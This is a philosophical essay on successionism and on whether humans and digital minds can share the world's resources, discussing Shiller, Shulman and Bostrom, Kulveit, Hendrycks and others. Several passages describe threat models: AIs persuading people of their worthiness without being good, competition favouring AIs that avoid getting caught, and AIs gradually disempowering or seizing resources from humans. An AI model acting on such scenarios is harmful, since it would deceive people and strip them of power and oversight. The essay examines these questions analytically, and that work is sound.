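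The weak point is the third step, because something else could explain why heating the climate is wrong. Perhaps we owe whoever comes after us a world in which they can live decently. Ruining the climate violates this duty, but having ordinary children on a healthy planet doesn't, even if artificial children would have been happier.

Shiller's point about mixed policies doesn't rule out this explanation, since a benefit can justify a harm even if we have no duty to provide it. A government might defend a reservoir that floods future farmland by pointing to the drinking water it will supply. It doesn't follow that the government has a duty to build every reservoir that would do more good than harm.

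The harm to people now alive may not be small either. If Scheffler is right, many of their projects would lose their point without future human generations. Shiller regards much of this attachment to humanity's survival as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But giving up even an unjustified attachment can harm a person greatly. His better answer is that every later generation would benefit, so even great harm to one or two generations might be small by comparison.

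### Looking for what can't be replaced

Shiller considers three things that humans might have and artificial minds might lack. The first is imperfection, since a life without obstacles might be happy but empty. He replies that engineers could build into artificial minds whatever limits make a life go best, and that humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already.

The second is our capacity to improve, since medicine might cure our diseases and even our bad tempers. Shiller expects it to be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. The third is diversity. Shiller says that humanity has been terrible for the diversity of everything else, and that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do.

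These are reasonable replies to people who think humanity has some special quality. At the end of the paper, Shiller says it isn't easy to see what in us could be valuable and irreplaceable, and he dismisses naturalness as ad hoc. But a value conservative who relies on Cohen's particular valuing doesn't claim that humanity has such a quality, and Shiller doesn't discuss this position. To answer it, he would need an argument against particular valuing, which the premise that artificial lives would be better doesn't provide.

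Shiller concedes that if preserving a species matters, we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities and give most resources to artificial creatures. That would satisfy some conservatives. Frick's reason to sustain humanity also requires only enough people for it to flourish, so the two may disagree mainly about how many people that is. A few villages could keep *Homo sapiens* going, but they probably couldn't maintain much of its science or its thousands of languages.

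### When the difference is vast

A successionist can accept that there are many appropriate responses to value and still object to people who have no inclination to create it. Suppose you could press a button that would fill a lifeless planet in a distant galaxy with beings whose art, friendships and happiness far surpassed ours. Pressing it would require no sacrifice and affect nobody else. Someone who said that she respects value but has no interest in producing any would seem not to have understood how good those lives would be, and her refusal would look more like indifference the further they surpassed ours.

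This is the best answer to Scanlon's distinction, and makes it hard to deny that we have *some* reason to create very valuable things. Faggella appeals to the same thought with the image of the flame. But a person might still decline to press the button because she wasn't sure what would happen, or because she thought nobody should start a civilization and then leave it alone.

Samuel gives a different reply: value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This reply works against the idea that the universe itself would prefer cleverer inhabitants. It works less well against Shiller, because his artificial creatures would have good lives from their own point of view.

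Now suppose that pressing the button also means no more human children will be born. The reason to press it is as strong as before, but there is now also a reason not to. A conservative can say that hesitating to press it doesn't show indifference to the artificial minds, just as a curator can love Picasso's work and still refuse to burn a Tintoretto to get a Picasso.

That reply is enough if the new civilization would be slightly better than ours, or even several times better. But if a conservative only gives humanity some finite extra weight, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and the conservative will have to press the button. Giving humanity a status that no gain can outweigh would avoid this, but it treats humanity as if it were a person. Limiting how much the gain can count would also avoid it, but comes close to the indifference that the successionist complained about.

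The comparison also depends on how good the human future would be. An article in Forethought's newsletter, which argues for handing decisions to AIs that pursue what is good, points out that the future is likely to be far from ideal in any case, so the handoff only has to be better than the alternative. This is fair, but the artificial future in the comparison should also be a likely one, not the best that Shiller or Faggella can imagine.

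### Preferring one's own kind

Some opponents object to replacement without comparing the value of the two futures. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), bases her opposition on a preference for her own kind, which she regards as biologically hardwired. Just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, she prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if it contains less total value. She doesn't think an impartial theory of value would support her view. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would agree that a worthy AI successor was worth trying to build.

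One objection is that a preference being hardwired doesn't show that we should act on it, since biology also gives people a wish to hurt their rivals, which decent people try to suppress. Panickssery could answer that the wish to hurt rivals is bad because it harms them, whereas preferring human descendants to artificial minds that don't exist yet harms nobody. That seems right, but like other kinds of partiality, this preference gives people who lack it no reason to favor human descendants.

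People's affections may also change, and an appeal to what people love protects humanity only while enough of them love it more than the alternatives. A comment on *Alignment and succession* imagines somebody who finds a future AI so compassionate and poetic that he prefers it to any children he might have, and lets it continue as his descendant. Like Panickssery, he is acting on love and not trying to maximize anything, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, likewise argues that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful.

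The preference for human descendants may still be enough to settle what should happen, because those who have it don't need to prove that successionists are mistaken. If most people have it, nobody can end human births without overriding their wishes, and Shiller says he doesn't want to override them.

### Why the idea spreads, and how far it has spread

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about why people find it attractive rather than whether it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this tension because it lets them see a possible catastrophe as a heroic achievement. It also appeals to people who want to be on the winning side of history.

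Statements that fit this description are easy to find. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that we shouldn't resist it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and has no further function after that.

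Kulveit's account may well be correct, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. One reader replied that a very similar essay could be written about the spread of concern for AI safety, and Kulveit admitted to overlapping worries about that movement. The account does give people who work on AI a reason to be suspicious of the argument for successionism if they find it a relief. It doesn't help us assess Shiller's premises, which we can examine without knowing how he felt when he wrote them.

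The brief counter-arguments in Kulveit's appendix are more useful here. He says that humanity is nowhere near the limits of how wise it could become, so we should wait until we are wiser before deciding whether to hand over the world. He also warns that an AI may get much better at persuading people without learning anything about ethics. A successor could therefore convince us that it is worthy when it isn't.

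There is little good data on support for successionism, and the best-known figure is about a different proposal. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports *handover*, which means giving an AI ultimate control over humanity's future. The estimate comes from the writer Ruxandra Teslo and isn't a poll. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. Handover needn't involve replacement, because people could live on under the AI's rule. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who expects this outcome and, though he doesn't prefer it, thinks it much better than everyone dying.

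In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, disagree sharply about the risk, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of the public. Still, the result is indirect evidence that open successionists are a small part of the public argument about extinction, which is mostly about whether it will happen.

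### Whether earlier hominids should have prevented us

One objection to refusing to make way for better minds is that, by the same reasoning, our ancestors perhaps should have refused to make way for us. Suppose that some hominids two million years ago could have understood the choice, and that their species had final value. If they had kept things as they were, there would have been no mathematics and no music of the kind we know, and few people think they should have done that.

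This leaves conservatives with a dilemma. They can say that the gain was great enough to outweigh the hominids' reason to preserve their species, but then an equally great gain could outweigh ours. Or they can say that no gain would have been enough, in which case the hominids should have prevented our existence.

Panickssery's post suggests an answer by contrasting our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them) with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet. The chimps in the story can complain that they had to give way to strangers, which no generation of our ancestors had to do. Our ancestors had and raised children much like themselves, and to prevent us they would have had to stop their slightly cleverer children from having children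 of their own.

However, the llamas sterilize the chimps, which would be wrong whatever one thinks about conservatism. For the case to match Shiller's proposal, the chimps would have to enjoy the llamas' company so much that they freely stopped breeding. Many people will still think something regrettable has happened, but the contrast with evolution is now less sharp, because in both cases a species ends and nobody suffers violence. The cases still differ in that we descend from the hominids, while the llamas don't descend from the chimps. A conservative who relies on this difference has to explain why descent matters, perhaps by appealing to a shared history, as Kahane and colleagues do.

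She can also accept that the hominids had a reason to prevent our rise. We benefited from it, so it isn't surprising that we approve. The llamas would approve of their own rise too, and artificial minds would presumably approve of theirs. We can be glad that the hominids didn't prevent our rise and still think they had a reason to.

This makes the case weaker evidence than it first appears, but the dilemma remains, since an impartial visitor might also judge that human history was worth the end of an earlier species. The case counts most strongly against an absolute rule that no species may ever give rise to a better one that replaces it. A conservative can drop that rule in cases of gradual descent and still object to clearing the planet for something people have built.

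### Once artificial minds exist

If artificial minds of the kind Shiller describes existed, value conservatism would protect them too, whoever had made them. Conscious minds would also easily qualify for protection under Nebel's principle, since things could go well or badly for them. A system valuable only as a tool would get no protection, however intelligent it was.

If a company created a million conscious minds and the public decided this was a terrible mistake, the public might be right, but that wouldn't entitle anybody to delete the minds. Conservatism could even come to favour artificial minds over us. If they had already replaced humanity and could bring it back by dismantling their own world, Cohen's principle would give them a reason not to, just as it favours the Christian rock label over the old All Souls.

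The principle of keeping existing valuable things favours those who exist when the decision is made, and people can take advantage of this. Someone who wants artificial minds to inherit the planet has a reason to create them first and argue about it afterwards. Anyone who objects should do so before the minds exist, because after that the question is how to treat them. Their claim to protection would not entitle them to humanity's place, though, because humans would still exist and have the same protection.

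Successionism would give the new minds less security than conservatism would. After replacing us, they would probably learn to design even better minds, and the argument for replacing us would then apply to them. Shiller hopes for a perpetual utopia, but its inhabitants could keep their places only until somebody designed happier ones. He might reply that their lives would already be close to the best possible, so no later improvement would be significant. But he also favours artificial creatures because they would make resources go further. A later design that was just as happy on half the energy would make them go further still, so there would still be a reason to replace the first successors.

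## Whether humans and digital minds can share the world

Even if resources are limited and whatever sustains humans can't also sustain better minds, as successionists argue, it doesn't follow that one side must have everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a division that would give humans and digital minds nearly all they could want. By digital minds they mainly mean conscious machines whose interests matter in their own right. They think such a division is much easier to describe than to maintain.

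### What makes a super-beneficiary

A *super-beneficiary* is a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom avoid that name because it might insult beings with extraordinarily good lives. They list nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, any one of which would be enough.

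A digital life could take less time and energy to create and sustain than a human one. A computer can copy a fully developed digital mind as soon as there is hardware to run the copy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. On fast enough hardware, a mind might also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

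Digital lives might also be better than human ones. Evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters that much. Engineers could build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains and never became boring. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could also build minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist.

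*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that this list doesn't distinguish between two possibilities. One digital mind might benefit more than one human, or a great many digital minds might together benefit more than humans do. The distinction affects how people could respond, since they can limit the number of digital minds but can't easily reduce what an existing one can enjoy.

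Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-patient* for a being with higher moral status than a human. If a human and a super-beneficiary both needed the last painkiller, the super-beneficiary would get more relief from it. A super-patient might get the same relief as the human, but that relief would matter more morally. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks such a status is possible, while others hold that no being can have a higher status than a person. The case for sharing doesn't depend on this disagreement, because digital minds with the same status as humans could still benefit far more than humans do from resources.

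### Dividing the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds", by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans (A), all to digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do (B), or 99.99% to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans (C). Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would find C about 99.99% as good as B. They say C may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. The utilitarian figure follows from the size of the shares, while the human figure is a judgment based on their expectation that digital minds would make the world many orders of magnitude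 richer.

Suppose that total resources grow a millionfold. If humans get 0.01% of them, they will have a hundred times what they have now, and the digital minds will still have 99.99% of the total. With the same share, humans would have only what they have today if resources grew ten-thousandfold, and a tenth of that if resources grew a thousandfold.

What the share consists of also matters. A ten-thousandth of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Northern Ireland, which is too small for eight billion people. But if digital minds could use the rest of the solar system, humans could keep the whole Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

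### Who can accept the division

People who care mainly about their own lives and families have good reason to accept C. Most of what they want requires far less than a hundred times today's resources, and digital minds with a generous share have less reason to fight them. Value conservatives can accept it too, because nobody has to destroy anything valuable to make room for the digital minds.

A consequentialist who is unsure which moral theory is true can also prefer C. Suppose she is undecided between a theory that counts only total well-being and one that counts only whether humans flourish. She scores each policy from 0 to 1 on each theory, assuming that super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being as humans from the same resources.

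| Policy | Total well-being | Human flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

If she thinks the theories are equally likely, A and B each score about 0.5 on average, and C scores about 0.95. C remains the best policy unless she gives the human theory a probability below about 1 in 9,000 or above about 91%.

Scoring both theories from 0 to 1 treats the stakes as equal under each, which a utilitarian may reject. If she compares amounts of well-being instead, the stakes under the total theory may be so large that she should choose B even if she thinks that theory is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility, but find it more plausible that she should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

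A strict maximizer would still object to leaving humans the last 0.01% of resources. Suppose humanity's present well-being is 1 unit, human well-being grows in proportion to resources, and the human share produces 100 units. Super-beneficiaries would get 100,000 units from the same resources, so giving that share to humans loses 99,900 units. That is a tiny proportion of the total, but 99,900 times humanity's present well-being.

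A conservative who gives humanity only a finite premium has the same problem, because she would still prefer B if that premium were less than 99,900 units.

### Copies, benefits and votes

Many people expect governments to pay everyone a basic income once machines do most of the work. Suppose a fixed fund pays each of eight billion humans $10,000 a year, and a million digital minds have an equal right to it. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, they outnumber humans after thirteen months, and the payment falls to about half. Ten months later it is less than $10 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human.

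A fixed share for humans as a group would avoid this, because new digital minds would divide only the digital share. But if copying continued, it would turn humans into a privileged class. With a quadrillion digital minds, even a 0.01% share for humans would leave each human about twelve times as rich as each digital mind.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. To test whether these would be fair, they imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely impose quotas, or make parents put up money for each child in advance. If such rules would be fair to humans, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

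They suggest a similar rule for elections, where someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies. This would stop a candidate from winning by making a million copies of herself, but it gets harder to apply once the copies have lived separate lives for ten years. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) add in *Artificial Persons* that artificial persons might also merge, or restore themselves from an earlier copy, so there may be no clear answer to how many there are. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law. Separate constitutions would keep humans from being outvoted at home, but would not protect them from a much stronger neighbour.

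Humans could also keep their votes but lose their influence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots become legal persons and outnumber human voters, whereas *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think elections might continue but matter less. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. The same might happen in a state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies.

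### Trade and property

A promise to leave humans 0.01% for ever is worth little if nobody can enforce it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that humans and advanced AIs with conflicting goals are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Both sides then attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

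They don't think a treaty would solve this, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides can make many small trades. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. If continuing trade adds 4 to the value of peace for each side, peace rises from 3 to 7, while a surprise attack is still worth 5. But trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by staying peaceful.

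This works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could last a long time, because even AIs that are better at everything might gain by leaving some work to humans. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that humans could live entirely on income from their property. AIs would own property too, and might leave human property alone because seizing it could damage the capital markets they relied on. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly describes a slow human economy beside a booming AI one, as long as the AIs respect human ownership of physical capital.

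The human share's small size would help protect it if digital minds acted as a group. They would gain only one part in ten thousand by taking it, so they would lose more in even a small war than they gained. But they may not act as a group, and a faction that owned a ten-thousandth of the world's resources could double its wealth by seizing the human share.

Humans could also lose their share without any theft. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable. If leasing land to data centres paid ten times as much as growing wheat, every wheat farmer might do it. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would make this easier, because AIs could then buy the land themselves. Any lasting division of resources would probably have to include some land and energy that humans are not allowed to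 sell.

### Competition and later generations

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to favour AIs that care little for humans. A company whose AI follows the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than a rival whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught", so the rival tends to win business and its AI gets copied more often. AIs could also design their successors, and millions of generations might pass in one human lifetime. Even if the first generation meant to keep any promise it made to humans, the AIs in power a century later might be very different.

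Such forecasts are uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. Events might go differently if progress stalled or people reacted strongly to their first losses. Still, a division meant to last forever has to survive the bad scenarios as well as the likely ones.

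Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the division and will design their successors to want the same. But it might be wrong to build minds that are sure to agree, just as many people would object to editing children's genes to make them loyal to their parents. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They also think engineers might be able to add a concern for humans without causing inner conflict.

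Their reply may show that creating such minds is permissible, but the minds' agreement would be poor evidence that the terms were fair, because engineers could also build a servant who loved serving. A better test is to reverse the roles. If an older species had created us and kept a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth, few of us would feel cheated, as long as the rest was enough for us to live well.

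### Eigenism and the value of copies

*Eigenism*, a later paper by Hendrycks (2026), offers a moral theory that would give digital minds their own reason to keep humans and would also give less weight to mass-produced minds. It proposes that a community should judge an outcome by adding up *c* × *w* for everyone in it, where *w* is a being's well-being and *c* is its *connectedness*, the share of the community's pattern that it carries. The pattern includes the community's memories, relationships, laws and history. Beings that carry the same piece of it split the credit equally.

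Suppose everyone in a community has a well-being of 10. Together, its members carry its whole pattern, so the total is 10. A fifth of the pattern, such as a common language, is generic. Then nine newcomers join for every member, each with a well-being of 1 and carrying only the generic fifth of the pattern.

1. The newcomers take nine-tenths of the credit for the generic fifth, which is 0.18 of the whole pattern.
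2. They contribute 0.18 × 1 = 0.18.
3. The original members keep 0.82 of the pattern and contribute 0.82 × 10 = 8.2.
4. The total falls from 10 to 8.38.

Adding more newcomers doesn't help, because together they can never contribute more than 0.2. Hendrycks uses this result against what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. He concludes that his theory prevents replacement.

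The formula prevents replacement by crowds of barely happy minds, but not by super-beneficiaries. If newcomers with a well-being of 1,000 replaced the original members, they would contribute 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, far more than the original 10. The formula therefore implies that a community should agree to disappear if its successors are happy enough and share even a little of its pattern. Hendrycks gives the example of a mayor who could sell Chicago's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful AI. His theory rules out the sale if the AI has no connection with the city, but an AI trained on human writing would have some.

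His theory supports sharing much better. Suppose the newcomers vastly outnumber the original members and give up 0.01% of their well-being to keep them. This loses 0.02 of value, while the original members add about 8 because they carry the four-fifths of the pattern that nobody else has. Once there are many newcomers, making more adds almost no value, so the maximizer has little reason left to want the last 0.01%.

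Under the discount for copies, a thousand identical minds share the value assigned to their common pattern, so their agony counts no more than the agony of one. This is an unpleasant consequence, because if each copy is conscious, a thousand beings are in pain. Hendrycks compares deleting redundant copies to closing browser tabs, which seems acceptable if what matters is preserving a pattern.

Hendrycks also gives two reasons why later minds might honour the arrangement. First, an AI that has spent years with a particular person shares a history with her that exists nowhere else, so it would lose part of itself if she died. Second, every advanced AI will one day be obsolete, so it has a reason to support a rule that protects earlier minds. His 2023 argument challenges both reasons, because AIs without such loyalties may win the competition. Later AIs could also adopt a rule that protected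 obsolete AIs but not humans, since they would expect to become obsolete themselves but not to become human.

### A people or a specimen

Shulman and Bostrom give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as examples to show that protecting a costly minority can be acceptable. Rhinos in a reserve may be doing well, but people decide where they live and whether they breed. If digital minds kept humans in this way, our species would survive but might lose much of what people value about humanity.

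A human share worth a hundred times today's resources could support universities, orchestras and thousands of languages, not just the few villages that would satisfy some conservatives. Kulveit and colleagues compare this kind of future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work and whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who have little influence over the states they live in. These peoples teach their children, argue about their traditions and change them, so their cultures are living ones rather than preserved specimens.

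People who own their share can decide what to do with it, including things the digital minds think foolish, but if they merely receive an allowance, they may have to remain the sort of humans their keepers find interesting. Cohen likewise didn't want All Souls to be a college that could never change its customs.

Value conservatism doesn't require humans to keep running everything else. Being the most powerful species isn't obviously valuable for its own sake, and humanity existed for a long time without governing the planet. But some practices, such as self-government, depend on real power. People don't govern themselves if they can vote only on matters the digital minds consider harmless. Sharing resources may therefore preserve the people, the species and most of the arts, but lose much of politics.

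### Whether to create super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have a reason not to create beings who would have a stronger claim to scarce resources than humans do. One defense of this view is that we have duties only to people who already exist, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would leave us no reason to limit climate change for future generations. A conservative can instead give extra weight to the interests of existing people while still counting the interests of those who don't yet exist.

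Limiting copying would prevent many of the claims that come from the number of digital minds. The maximizer wants the last 0.01% partly to make more minds, and minds that don't exist have no claim to it. But even if no more were ever made, existing digital minds could benefit from everything humans have. With more hardware, a mind could run faster and so live more years of experience in each calendar year.

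Digital minds might benefit more from resources than humans would, but people don't usually think that one person has a claim to another's property just because they would benefit more from it. A cheerful family might enjoy a house far more than the gloomy widower who owns it, but that doesn't entitle them to it. If digital minds have enough to live well, humans can apply the same principle to them. The principle is harder to defend when the minds are in need and humans are rich, which could happen if people made far more digital minds than their share of resources could support.

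*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that AI persons would have a basic right to continue existing, and considers whether this might include a right to the energy they need. Current software practices would constantly violate such a right. A company might run a million minds for a week and then delete them to make room for a newer version, although each could have lived for centuries. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that we must respect persons once they exist, so they think we should first ask whether to create them.

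A company that created a mind could set aside money to keep it running. If running it cost £100 a year and investments reliably earned 2% after inflation, £5,000 would pay for it indefinitely. A company that made a million minds would need £5 billion. The fund would also have to survive every change of government and every later generation of minds that might prefer to spend the money on themselves.
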